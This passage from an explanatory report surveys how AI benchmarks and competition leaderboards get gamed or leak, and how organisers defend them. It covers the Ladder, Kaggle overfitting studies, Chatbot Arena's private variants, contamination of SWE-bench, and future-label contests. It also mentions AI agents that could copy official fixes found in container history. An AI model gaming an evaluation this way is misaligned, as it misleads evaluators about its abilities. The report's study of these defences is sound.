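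Once organisers publish the private scores, the private test set is no longer fresh either. For a series of contests, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning the used one into practice data after each round. This requires collecting and labelling all the sets in advance.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder algorithm, limits how often the displayed score can change. The leaderboard shows each team's best score so far and updates it only when a new entry beats it by more than a fixed step. The new score is rounded to the nearest multiple of that step. With a step of one point and a best score of 80, an entry that scores 80.7 leaves the displayed score at 80, while one that scores 81.3 raises it to 81.

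With one-point steps the displayed score can rise at most about 100 times, however many entries a team uploads. This limits how many different sequences of feedback a team could receive, and so how many different entries it could build in response. The test set has to give accurate scores for only that limited number of entries. For k uploads and n test cases, Blum and Hardt prove that the displayed best score is, with high probability, within a constant multiple of

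(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

of the true one, if the step is of about the same size. On an ordinary leaderboard the error can grow like √(k/n), so the Ladder does far better when there are many uploads. They also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than a multiple of √(log k/n).

The Ladder's guarantees are too loose for contests of ordinary size. With 4,000 test cases and 400 uploads, even the best step size guarantees only that the displayed score is within about 21 points of the truth, with 95 percent confidence. By comparison, the boosting attack gains just ten points on a leaderboard with no defence. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), organisers would need a million test cases to guarantee an error of at most one point. But the same paper notes that nobody had found an attack that causes as much error as the guarantee allows, so the Ladder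 may work better in practice.

Simulations by Blum and Hardt support this. They adapted the boosting attack to the Ladder by keeping only the sheets that raised the displayed score. The attack then gained no more than the roughly 2.3 points expected from picking the luckiest of 400 uploaded sheets. Each new record makes the next one less likely, so the attacker collects only a few useful sheets.

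Choosing the step in advance is hard, so another version of the method sets it automatically. This version requires a new entry to beat the previous best by at least one standard error of the difference between their scores. On a test of 4,000 questions, the new entry must gain 0.5 percentage points if exactly one of the two is right on 10 percent of the questions, but only 0.22 points if that happens on 2 percent.

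Under the Ladder, even an honest team can no longer tell an idea that almost worked from one that failed badly. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to the Photo Quality contest through the Ladder, the ranking barely changed, and the few swaps among the top ten were not statistically significant. But the teams had produced those submissions with Kaggle's full feedback, so the replay can't show how well they would have done with less.

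The Ladder also has weaknesses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that tests one input variable at a time and keeps whichever caused the last jump in the displayed score. In a simulation with shuffled answers, which no variable could truly predict, the attack picked ten variables that all matched the public answers by chance. Teams can also get around the Ladder with extra accounts, because a new account has no previous best and so always gets a real score for its first upload. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, which would reduce the feedback further.

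### The reusable holdout

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues take a related approach in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it reports the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-out score with random noise added. The noise limits how much any single held-out example can affect the reported score, and therefore how much the analyst can learn about that example.

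With Thresholdout, each large disagreement between the training and held-out scores uses up part of a fixed budget, and the held-out data need replacing once the budget runs out. Analysts whose models don't overfit can keep making queries for a long time, but the answers that warn of overfitting are noisy. Thresholdout is also hard to use in a contest where teams submit only test-set predictions, because the host has no training score for comparison. A code competition could use it more easily.

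### What happened in 120 Kaggle contests

In a 2019 study, Roelofs and colleagues looked for adaptive overfitting in 120 Kaggle classification contests. They chose contests with at least 1,000 submissions and one of five common scoring rules, then compared each submission's public and private scores. If teams had fitted their entries to the public questions, public scores should have kept rising while private scores levelled off.

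They analysed the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy in most detail. In all but one, private scores rose with public scores and stayed close to them. They then looked only at the top tenth of submissions by public score, where overfitting should be worst. The table shows their results for the four accuracy contests with the most submissions, along with the gain from a boosting attack with 450 uploads (five a day for 90 days) on a yes-or-no test of the same size.

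| Contest | Submissions | Public test cases | Possible gain from boosting | Private scores of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 1.4 points | about the same as public |
| Allstate purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 2.8 points | about 1 point lower |
| Speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 12 points | about 1 point higher |
| Cdiscount product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 0.9 points | about the same as public |

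Three of these contests had public tests so large that even a deliberate attack by one team would have gained little, so their lack of overfitting is unsurprising. The speech contest is more informative because its public test had only 3,171 cases and teams made over 24,000 submissions. Its leading entries still did slightly better on the private test.

The study did find small effects. For every submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how likely its gap would be if the test had been split at random. Large gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top tenth, and less common among teams' first submissions. Mild overfitting would produce this pattern. But the calculation ignores that similar entries tend to have similar gaps, and on a test with hundreds of thousands of cases even a trivial gap is statistically significant.

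Five accuracy contests had clearly larger average gaps, but each had another likely cause. One had not split its test data at random. Another had about 4,000 test cases from only seven people. The remaining three had a public or private test of 90 to 209 cases. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum, though they say that a reliable recommendation needs more research.

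Sculley and colleagues write that these results deeply surprised them. They also cite work on ImageNet, where models ranked in nearly the same order on newly collected pictures as on the original test set, which had been heavily used for years.

### Why there was so little overfitting

Blum and Hardt suggest that teams are in effect running the Ladder on themselves when they use the leaderboard only to check whether an entry is clearly better than their last. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers another explanation, which is that competitors' models resemble one another. If the models make the same mistakes, their scores differ less by chance, so picking the highest score is less likely to reward luck. According to theoretical work cited in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a test is also harder to overfit when each question has many possible answers.

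Leaderboard feedback may even reduce another kind of overfitting. Teams usually tune their models on their own validation set and can overfit to it. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020), a review of six contests, suggests that teams discover this when their leaderboard score is disappointing.

Incentives probably matter at least as much. Kaggle's competitors know that the private ranking decides who wins, so they have little reason to pursue public gains that won't carry over to it. The study therefore can't show what would happen without a private leaderboard. Roelofs and colleagues question whether common practices such as limiting reuse of a test set make results more reliable. But all of their contests had a private test, and Kaggle limits how often teams can upload, so their results are equally consistent with these measures being unnecessary or effective.

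Some of these explanations also hold for language models. Many entries in the LLM Efficiency Challenge were versions of the same few base models, so they probably shared much of their luck. But tests for language models often have hundreds of questions instead of tens of thousands, which makes selection luck much larger. The Kaggle comparison also can't detect contamination, since a model trained on the whole test will do equally well on both halves. And many rankings of language models have no closing date and no private part, so entrants compete for the public score itself. The Kaggle result is therefore good evidence about large, randomly split tests with a private final ranking, but it gives little reassurance about small, permanent leaderboards.

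### Extra accounts: Baidu and ImageNet

The best-known case of rule-breaking involved the ImageNet test server, which stayed open after each yearly contest and allowed two submissions a week. In June 2015 the organisers announced that a team at the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in about six months, including more than 40 within five days. Baidu had recently reported an error rate of 4.58 percent, below Google's 4.82. The organisers barred the team from submitting for a year. Baidu apologised and dismissed the team's leader.

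Luck alone would not have gained Baidu much. With 100,000 test images, the standard error at that error rate is about 0.07 points. Picking the best of 200 equally good and unrelated entries would gain 0.18 points, compared with 0.15 for the roughly 48 submissions that the rules allowed in that time. The true gains would be lower because a team's entries usually resemble one another. The extra submissions were more useful for learning which settings worked, which rival teams could do only at the permitted rate. The case also shows that a team can easily evade a submission limit when accounts are free, and that organisers may take months to notice.

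### Publishing only the best score

On a permanent leaderboard, a developer that can test many models privately and publish one result may not need extra accounts to game the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers and the operators turn the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64 percent of the votes between them, excluding ties. Most of the paper's writers were at Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere's own models compete on the site.

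"The Leaderboard Illusion," a study of Chatbot Arena, counted 27 private Meta models on the site's main leaderboard in the run-up to the release of Meta's language model Llama 4 in April 2025, and another 16 on its leaderboard for images. Google had ten private models, and academic labs had none. Developers could withdraw a model without its score being published.

To measure the gain from having multiple entries, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their models. The copies got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing many variants but reported inconsistent figures, about 100 points for ten variants in one part of the paper and about 50 points for 20 in another.

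LMArena rejects these numbers in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and it estimates the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it adds that the simulation mixes up luck with real differences in quality between variants. It argues that helping developers find the best variant is part of a benchmark's job, and that only the gain from luck is an error, which fades as new visitors vote.

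The operators are probably right about how much luck can raise a score. The two identical copies each had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference between them is unremarkable. Publishing the better of two equal models gains only about six points on average. The best of 27 equal variants, measured with the same margin of error, would score about 21 points too high. With three times as many votes, the excess would be about 12 points, close to the operators' figure.

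Selective reporting remains a problem even when luck plays no part. If developers can test dozens of models and publish only the winner, the leaderboard rewards them for building models to suit its voters. Willison, a blogger who covers language models, objected that the operators' first reply skipped this point. The Llama 4 release was an example. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". More votes would not have corrected the ranking, since voters presumably did prefer the customised model.

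The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues say the operators let a few favoured companies test many variants under an unstated policy. LMArena replies that any developer can do this if there is capacity, that Cohere itself tested nine unreleased models in early 2025, and that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules had not made this clear.

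Private testing gives developers data as well as scores. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 30 percent. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70 percent Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with a language model as the judge, so the gain on the live site could differ.

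The operators later changed some of their rules. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* announced that from June 2025 it would publish a list of retired models, and from July 2025 it would release all votes behind the leaderboard. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model that developers tested before release carries a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on the released version. A developer that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

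These changes address luck and switched models, but not selective reporting. Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to publish every score, including those for private variants, and to limit the number of variants, for instance to three at a time. The 2026 policy still allows several variants with no stated limit, and the operators still share the scores of unreleased models only with those models' developers.

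### A fresh sample for every submission

In Stanford's Predictive AI Evaluation Competition (NeurIPS, 2026), teams write a program that predicts whether a given AI system will answer a given question correctly, without running that system. The competition limits gaming by changing the test questions each time.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* describes a competition with no separate open phase with its own test data. For each submission, the platform draws a new sample of at most 1,000 system-question pairs from a hidden pool and shows the detailed results only to the team and the organisers. The final evaluation uses the same hidden subset for all teams. The organisers also grade each team's code and technical report by hand and try to reproduce its results.

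The score rewards programs that learn from little evidence. For each combination of an AI system and a benchmark, the program makes its predictions six times, after seeing the outcomes of 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 other questions. The platform computes the *Brier score* each time, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It combines the six scores as

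0.1·B₀ + 0.2·B₁ + 0.2·B₃ + 0.2·B₇ + 0.2·B₁₅ + 0.1·B₃₁

and averages the results over all combinations. Lower is better, and a program that always predicts 0.5 gets 0.25.

*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition entry that relies on simple counting and does not use the text of the questions. It starts from a success rate based on public results, gives this rate the weight of two observations, and updates it after each observed outcome. The entry scored 0.188 in its only online run and 0.200 on public development data, where starting from 50 percent did just as well.

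Drawing a new sample of questions for each upload makes the boosting attack much harder, because scores from different uploads refer to different questions. A lucky score also helps little, because the final evaluation uses another sample. Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* for combining hidden questions with random variation, while keeping the test's design public so that outsiders can judge it.

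Sampling also gives honest teams noisier feedback. The contest uses only combinations with at least 80 questions, so a sample of 1,000 questions can include at most twelve of them, and some are much harder to predict than others. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, even a program that predicted every true rate exactly would get a score with a standard error of about 0.02, which is more than the difference between the two scores that Ergun and colleagues report. A team whose score rises slightly after it changes its program can't easily tell whether the program improved or the sample was easier.

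The detailed feedback also reveals success rates in the hidden pool. If a program always predicts 0, its squared error is 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one, so its Brier score equals the AI system's success rate. A single upload would therefore show the success rate for every combination of system and benchmark in the sample. Because the labels stay the same between submissions, a team could store these rates in a table for its next program to use. The rules forbid teams from extracting private test data or working out which systems and benchmarks the labels stand for, and the organisers could catch a program containing such a table when they review the code.

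## How closed tests leak and how they are protected

The attacks on leaderboards all rely on scores, but teams have also found hidden answers, or strong hints about them, in the files that organisers handed out. A language model may also have been trained on the answers before the contest began. Organisers can block most of these routes by scoring entries on tasks that did not exist when the entries became final. However, they then have to wait for results, can't try out the test beforehand, and get scores that are hard to compare with others.

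### Clues in the files

Organisers usually prepare a test set by cutting, sorting and relabelling a larger dataset, and any of these steps can leave traces that depend on the answers. Sculley and colleagues describe four cases from Kaggle contests.

One contest was a search for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations. According to HeroX's listing, *SETI Breakthrough Listen*, teams competed for $15,000 by finding anomalous signals in telescope scans. Nobody has a confirmed recording of an alien signal, so the organisers added artificial ones to some of the scans. The files' timestamps and the precision of their numbers turned out to be related to the answers, so a team could sort the files without looking for a signal. The relationship would arise if adding a signal took an extra processing step, which would change when the file was saved and could change how many digits its numbers had.

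In a contest with the data company TalkingData, the order of the rows gave a clue to the answers. Databases often store records in groups, for example all the buyers first and then everybody else. If someone exports such a table and deletes the answer column without shuffling the rows, a record's position still roughly shows its group.

Shuffling can also fail. In Predict AI Model Runtime, a contest on forecasting how fast AI programs run, a shared random seed caused the leak. Computers generate "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If organisers shuffle the training and test data with the same seed, a team can work out the shuffle from the training data, where it has the answers, and undo it in the test data.

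In the fourth case, the leak came from a description of the test data that was already public, not from the files. Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) asked teams to predict the time until the next miniature earthquake from the vibrations of rock samples in a laboratory. Even a summary of the test data is useful, because a team that knows the typical interval between quakes in the test period, for instance, can scale all its predictions to match, or train only on the stretches of data that look most similar.

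Organisers could catch many such leaks before the contest by training a small model on incidental features alone, such as row number, file size, timestamp and number of decimal places. If the model predicted the answers better than chance, something would be wrong with the files. This check would not have helped in the LANL contest, where the organisers would have needed to search the published literature for their own data.

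An unshuffled test caused trouble again in 2025, in a NeurIPS contest on EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity. The contest drew 1,183 teams or single participants and more than 8,000 submissions. In its *Final Leaderboard*, the organisers admit that they did not shuffle the samples in Challenge 2, one of the contest's two parts, so neighbouring samples probably came from the same person. If all of a person's samples have the same correct answer, a team can exploit this by averaging its predictions over a run of neighbours. Averaging nine predictions cuts the typical error to a third if the errors are unrelated.

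Several contestants had asked whether they could use the order, and the organisers gave them contradictory answers. Some teams may therefore have used it in good faith while others believed it was forbidden. The advantage was small. Always predicting the average would score 1, lower was better, and only three teams got below 0.99, with a best score of 0.978. The organisers decided to award the two challenges separately, so that the flawed one could not affect who won the sound one, and raised another $2,500 for prizes. But nobody can tell from the published scores whether the same three teams would have led Challenge 2 on shuffled data.

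Tests of programming ability have also leaked through their files. The best known is SWE-bench, which asks an AI system to fix a real problem reported in a public software project (an *issue*). It has 2,294 tasks from twelve projects written in Python, according to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026). A subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers screened, SWE-bench Verified, became the industry's standard ranking. Testers supply each project in a *container*, a packaged copy with everything needed to run it. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), these containers included the project's later history, which contained the official fix, so an AI agent could look through the history and copy the answer. The same thing later happened with SWE-Bench Pro, a successor for which preventing contamination was a main design aim.

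### Models that have already read the test

Teams often can't rule out contamination in a language model they did not train themselves. It is especially likely when a benchmark uses issues and fixes from popular software projects, because model developers have good reasons, unrelated to the benchmark, to train on public code. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), a study of SWE-bench, points out that some of the benchmark's issues predate the training data cutoffs of several models tested on it.

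Researchers can look for contamination by asking a model to write out the official fix and checking how often it reproduces the text exactly. Short fixes have few sensible wordings, so some overlap is expected, and researchers need comparable code from outside the benchmark as a baseline. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* cites work by Liang and colleagues (2025) in which leading models reproduced SWE-bench fixes far more often than they reproduced such outside code. It also cites OpenAI tests in which every leading model examined could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some SWE-bench Verified tasks.

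It is harder to say how much this raises the scores. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks it had identified as contaminated and recalculated the results of the ten leading entries. Scores fell by up to 11.8 percent of their original value on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9 percent on Multi-SWE-bench, which covers other programming languages. The drop was larger for harder tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, all ten leading entries lost more than 20 percent on tasks that would take a person one to four hours, but less than 10 percent on tasks of under an hour. This fits the idea that memory helps most where a model could not have found the fix without it. But the contaminated tasks may also have been easier for another reason, such as coming from better-documented projects, and this kind of recalculation cannot separate that effect from contamination.

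A test can leak even if it is never posted on the internet. A closed model runs only on its developer's computers, so a tester has to send the questions there. The developer could store them, get an expert or a stronger model to answer them, and train the next model on the results. A developer may promise not to, but the tester can't check. Sculley and colleagues therefore treat a test as leaked once anyone has sent it over a network. This rule is usually stricter than necessary, since many questions sent to a model never end up in training data, but it means organisers don't have to guess what happens on other companies' computers. Under this rule, a secret test can give one clean measurement of a closed model, and after that it counts as public.

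### Running entries offline

In an offline code competition, a team uploads its program together with the model's parameters, and the test never leaves the organisers' machines. Because the program has no internet access, it can't send the questions to anybody or query a stronger model. The organisers of the AI Mathematical Olympiad prizes protect their specially written problems in this way.

Offline contests give teams slow feedback. NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, an account of its winning Olympiad entry, describes team members in the United States submitting a model every evening and waiting five hours for its score on 50 problems. Colleagues in Armenia and Europe then spent their day changing the model for the next attempt. Offline contests also exclude closed models, because their developers won't hand over the parameters. They therefore compare only models that teams can download and that are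 small enough to run on the organisers' hardware.

Isolation also can't remove information already inside the entry or the test. A model trained on the test questions retains what it learned from them, and an agent in a container that holds the official fix can find it without the internet. Teams also still receive their scores, so the methods Whitehill used to recover labels would work against an offline test too, unless the organisers limit that feedback or make it less precise.

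### Labels that do not exist yet

Some organisers publish the test questions before anyone has the answers. In CAFA 5, the fifth Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation, teams received a large set of proteins and predicted the function of each. The organisers then waited for biologists to publish new experimental results and scored the predictions for the proteins those results covered. Sculley and colleagues count this among the strongest protections, because nobody can leak a label that doesn't exist yet, through a careless file or a model's training data.

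The CAFA proteins were public, so teams could study them freely and even use a closed model. A few people might still have had an advantage, because a biologist with unpublished results for a protein would have known the answer early. Some results may also have been published before anyone entered them in the databases used for scoring.

The larger weakness is that the organisers don't choose which proteins are scored. Laboratories study proteins that interest them, often because of a link to a disease, so the scored proteins are not a random sample of those in the contest. The answers are also incomplete. If an experiment shows that a protein has one function, a team that correctly predicted a second, undiscovered function will seem to have made a mistake. An entry that predicts only well-studied functions may therefore score higher than one that is right more often.

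### Data collected after the deadline

When answers accumulate quickly, organisers can collect both questions and answers after entries close. In the WSDM Cup, a contest attached to a conference on web search and data mining, teams wrote programs to predict which of two chatbots' answers a visitor to Chatbot Arena would vote for. After the deadline, the organisers gathered new conversations and votes and ran the frozen programs on them, so no model could have been trained on the test conversations.

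But between the two periods, new chatbots join the site and visitors ask about different things. If a program does worse on the new votes than on the old ones, it may have overfitted to the old votes, or the new votes may involve chatbots whose style was absent from the old ones. The M5 sales contest had the same ambiguity when June turned out differently from earlier years. The distinction matters to a researcher who wants to know why the score fell, but hardly to a buyer who wants to use the program next month, since the later score is the relevant one either way.

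The Konwinski Prize, or K Prize, applied this design to programming. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, announced it in December 2024 and promised $1 million to the first open-source AI to solve 90 percent of a new version of SWE-bench. Konwinski (2024) explains in *konwinski prize* that SWE-bench's test set is public, so entrants can train on it, and that most models have been trained on the underlying projects anyway. He had always wondered how the ranking would change if the test weren't public.

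His team adapted SWE-bench's software for collecting issues and installed the scoring on Kaggle. Teams submitted their programs and models by a deadline, after which nobody could change them. The organisers then waited for people to report new problems in projects on GitHub, the main website for shared code, and for the projects to fix them. Each new issue became a test question, and the project's own tests showed whether an entry's fix worked. Only models with published parameters could take part. Albergotti (2024), in *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems*, adds that Kaggle supplied computing power for small developers, and that the best entry would get at least $50,000 even if it fell short of 90 percent.

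Round one of the K Prize closed in March 2025 with 616 teams. In *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025), the founder wrote that collecting the test would begin only after the round closed and that the first winners would be announced on 11 June.

A contestant could still, in principle, plant a test problem, because GitHub is open to everyone. They could report a problem that their entry was built to solve and offer the project a fix. The project's maintainers would have to accept the fix, which makes this difficult to do at scale. But the prize was a million dollars, and with low scores even a few planted problems could decide the ranking.

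### The Konwinski Prize scores and SWE-bench

Eduardo Rocha de Andrade won round one, solving 7.5 percent of the issues and receiving $50,000, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*. Konwinski does not seem to have published a score from any later round, though he wrote in March 2025 that work on the next phase had begun.

The best SWE-bench entry had reached 55 percent when the prize was announced. The contest's 7.5 percent does not prove that SWE-bench scores were mostly memory, because the contest did not include the top models. Digital Watch roughly concluded that they were mostly memory, and wrote that "top AI models" had solved just 7.5 percent. The next table shows how much else differed between the tests.

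| Test | Models | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, December 2024 | any, including closed ones | 55% |
| Konwinski Prize round one, entries of March 2025 | open models only | 7.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | over 70% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 2025 | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | 23% |

Contamination alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the first two rows. A fall from 55 to 7.5 percent is a loss of 86 percent of the original score, while the largest loss that *BenchChecker* found on SWE-bench Verified was 11.8 percent. Even if contamination had inflated the 55 percent as much as it did the score of the worst-affected entry on Multi-SWE-bench, the corrected score would be about 24 percent. The true effect may be larger, because these corrections cover only the contamination that researchers detected, but it would have to be much larger to explain the gap.

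Weaker models probably account for a good part of the rest. Entrants could use only open models that ran on the contest's hardware. Task difficulty also matters, as the last two rows of the table illustrate. In *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), the same two models fell from over 70 percent to 23 percent on a new test. The new test's designers tried to prevent contamination, but they also chose longer tasks that require changes in several files, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the drop.

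Faulty tests are another possibility. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6 percent of that benchmark, made up of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 percent, even though 93 paid professional developers had screened it, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after an audit estimated that roughly 30 percent of its tasks were also broken. The Konwinski Prize's organizers had three months to collect and check their issues. If the tests for 30 percent of those issues had rejected every correct fix, even a perfect programmer would have scored only 70 percent and missed the million-dollar prize.

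Faulty tests also make contamination harder to spot in the old benchmark. Some tests require a detail that the problem report never mentions, such as a particular function name. A model that remembers the official fix will pass such a test, but one that solves the problem independently may fail. OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent within six months. If all 82 faulty tests rejected every independent solution, a model without such knowledge could score at most about 84 percent, so scores were approaching the range in which further gains could come from memory.

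The organisers could have distinguished between these explanations fairly easily. Running the winning entry on SWE-bench Verified would have shown how the same program did on old, public issues. Running a leading closed model on the new issues straight after the deadline would have shown how hard they were. The second test would have broken the rule about sending questions over a network, but the rule was no longer needed by then because the issues were public on GitHub and the contest entries were frozen. Without either result, the 7.5 percent score shows that the open entries of early 2025 could rarely fix new issues unaided, but not what SWE-bench scores would have been without contamination.

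### Generating new test cases

Organisers do not have to wait for real-world data if a computer can produce both the questions and the answers. The White-Box Estimation Challenge of 2026, on the platform AIcrowd, works this way. According to AIcrowd's *Challenges*, it offers more than $100,000 in prizes. Entrants are given the parameters of a neural network and must predict the average output of each neuron more accurately than by running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. The error of that method shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, and entries have a limited computing budget. Organisers have no such limit, so they can get nearly exact answers by brute force.

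In the contest's first phase, the platform scored each entry on 50 public networks and 50 private ones. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the entrant marius_binner pointed out a rival submission that used exactly the same amount of computing on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. Both groups come from the same random source, so a program has no legitimate reason to treat them differently. A program that recognised the public networks and looked up stored answers for some of them would produce this pattern.

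Chance is a poor explanation. Suppose that the amount of computing varied on only ten of the 100 networks. If this had nothing to do with which networks were public, the probability that all ten would be among the public 50 is

C(50,10)/C(100,10) ≈ 0.0006

or about one in 1,700, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With more than ten, it would be smaller still.

The organisers did not comment on that submission in their reply, but explained that it would not affect the prizes. After each phase, every team selects up to two entries, and the organisers re-run these on new networks generated from secret, previously unused seeds. Only the results of this re-run count towards the prizes. Because new networks are easy to generate, the organisers can decide how many to use after seeing how close the leading entries are.

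This protection works only if the seed stays secret and unused, which did not happen in Predict AI Model Runtime. It protects the answers but not the rest of the scoring. Participants found flaws in flopscope, the software that counts how much computing an entry uses. If flopscope misses some operations, an entry can exceed its computing budget and so be more accurate on any network, old or new. The organisers planned to fix some of the reported flaws, release a new version and rescore all affected submissions before the re-run for the second phase.

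Few tasks suit this method. A program can generate random networks or arithmetic problems and compute the right answers, but it can't generate a realistic bug report or a new protein. Generated test cases also all come from the same procedure. This isn't a drawback in the estimation challenge, because the aim is to do well on exactly this family of networks. But with generated word problems, a model might learn the few templates behind them and fail when a person phrases a question differently.

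### Delay, difficulty and repeatability

Waiting for new data delays results by months. Teams couldn't submit during the Konwinski Prize's collection period, so a team with a new idea had to wait for the next round to try it. Results may also come too late to help a company choose between models, since developers will have released new ones by then.

It is also hard to set the difficulty of a test that doesn't exist yet. Konwinski offered his prize for solving 90 percent of the issues, and the best entry solved 7.5 percent. The EEG organisers found that hardly anyone could beat a constant guess in Challenge 2. When nearly all entries fail, the ranking depends on a few successes. A rehearsal would help. The Konwinski team, for instance, could have used the same software to collect issues from the previous three months and tried a few open models on them. Some models might have seen those issues,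 so the rehearsal would have given an upper estimate, but a best score of 10 or 15 percent would have been enough to suggest that the 90 percent target was too high.

Other researchers can't repeat a closed test's measurement afterwards. If the organisers publish the test, models trained later may have been trained on it, and if they keep it secret, outsiders have to take the scores on trust. Sculley and colleagues accept this because they rank robustness above reproducibility for evaluating language models. Organisers can at least make the methods repeatable. Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* scores entries on recorded AI responses that it has never released, but the top ten teams must publish their code to appear in the final ranking.

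First Proof, a recurring test of AI systems on research mathematics, uses each set of problems once and then publishes it. It can therefore include closed models, since it doesn't matter if the problems leak afterwards. In October 2026, it gave five systems 24 hours each on ten new problems, all within four days. First Proof (2026) published the problems, solutions, referee reports and system logs nine days after testing ended. Outsiders can therefore check the grading, but they can't test a newer model under the same conditions. The procedure takes a lot of skilled work. Thirty expert reviewers met for two days to grade the solutions, and the organisers need new problems for every batch.

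Progress between batches is hard to measure because each batch has different problems. The best system in October was ProofCouncil, a *harness*, meaning software around a model that feeds it tasks, stores its notes and passes on its actions. It solved nine problems, two more than in the previous batch, and the OpenAI model underneath it also gained two, reaching seven. First Proof interprets this as improvement, and it probably is, but with ten problems per batch, a slightly easier selection could produce the same gain. Running the previous batch's systems on the new problems would show how much of the gain came from better models. Contests with frozen entries could do this easily because the organisers already have last year's programs.

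## How much of a ranking is chance

A closed phase removes one bias from the final ranking, because teams can't tune their entries to a test that gives them no feedback, but chance still affects the ranking. If the organisers had picked other tasks of the same kind, every score would have been a little higher or lower. On tests of 50 or 120 tasks, these shifts are often larger than the gaps in score between neighbouring places.

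### The error in a single score

The standard error of a leaderboard score, √(p(1 − p)/n), applies to final scores too. For an entry that solves 34 of 50 problems, this gives

√(0.68 × 0.32/50) ≈ 0.066

or 6.6 percentage points. For an entry that solves 24 percent of 120 tasks, it gives

√(0.24 × 0.76/120) ≈ 0.039

or 3.9 points. A range of two standard errors on either side should contain the true success rate about 95 percent of the time. That range runs from about 55 to 81 percent for the first entry and from 16 to 32 percent for the second. Halving it takes four times as many tasks.

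The formula treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger set. Someone who only wants to know which team solved the most of these 50 problems needs no margin of error, but people usually quote a score to predict how a system will do on other problems. The formula also assumes that the tasks are unrelated. In the Kaggle contest whose 4,000 test cases came from seven people, the real margin of error may be closer to that of a test with only seven cases.

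Many programs also make random choices while they run, so the same entry can get different scores on the same tasks. A 2020 contest in black-box optimisation, where programs search for good settings for machine-learning models, was checked for this kind of luck. According to *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (2021), the organisers ran the 65 teams' programs repeatedly on each problem, then randomly resampled the results 10,000 times and ranked the teams again each time. They concluded that lucky random seeds had not determined the final ranking. But every resample used the same problems, so the analysis can't show whether different problems would have changed the order.

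### Comparing entries task by task

Two entries in a contest normally face the same tasks. If the tasks happen to be hard, both scores fall, and the difference between them may barely change. Comparing the entries as if each had taken a separate test therefore wastes information. The invented results below, for three entries on 20 tasks, show how much this matters.

| Number of tasks | Entry A | Entry B | Entry C |
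|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | solved | solved | solved |
| 6 | solved | solved | failed |
| 2 | solved | failed | solved |
| 4 | solved | failed | failed |
| 4 | failed | failed | solved |
| 2 | failed | failed | failed |
| **Total solved** | **14** | **8** | **8** |

A leads both B and C by 30 points. If the entries had taken separate tests, each difference would have a standard error of 15 points, and A's lead over B would be as convincing as its lead over C.

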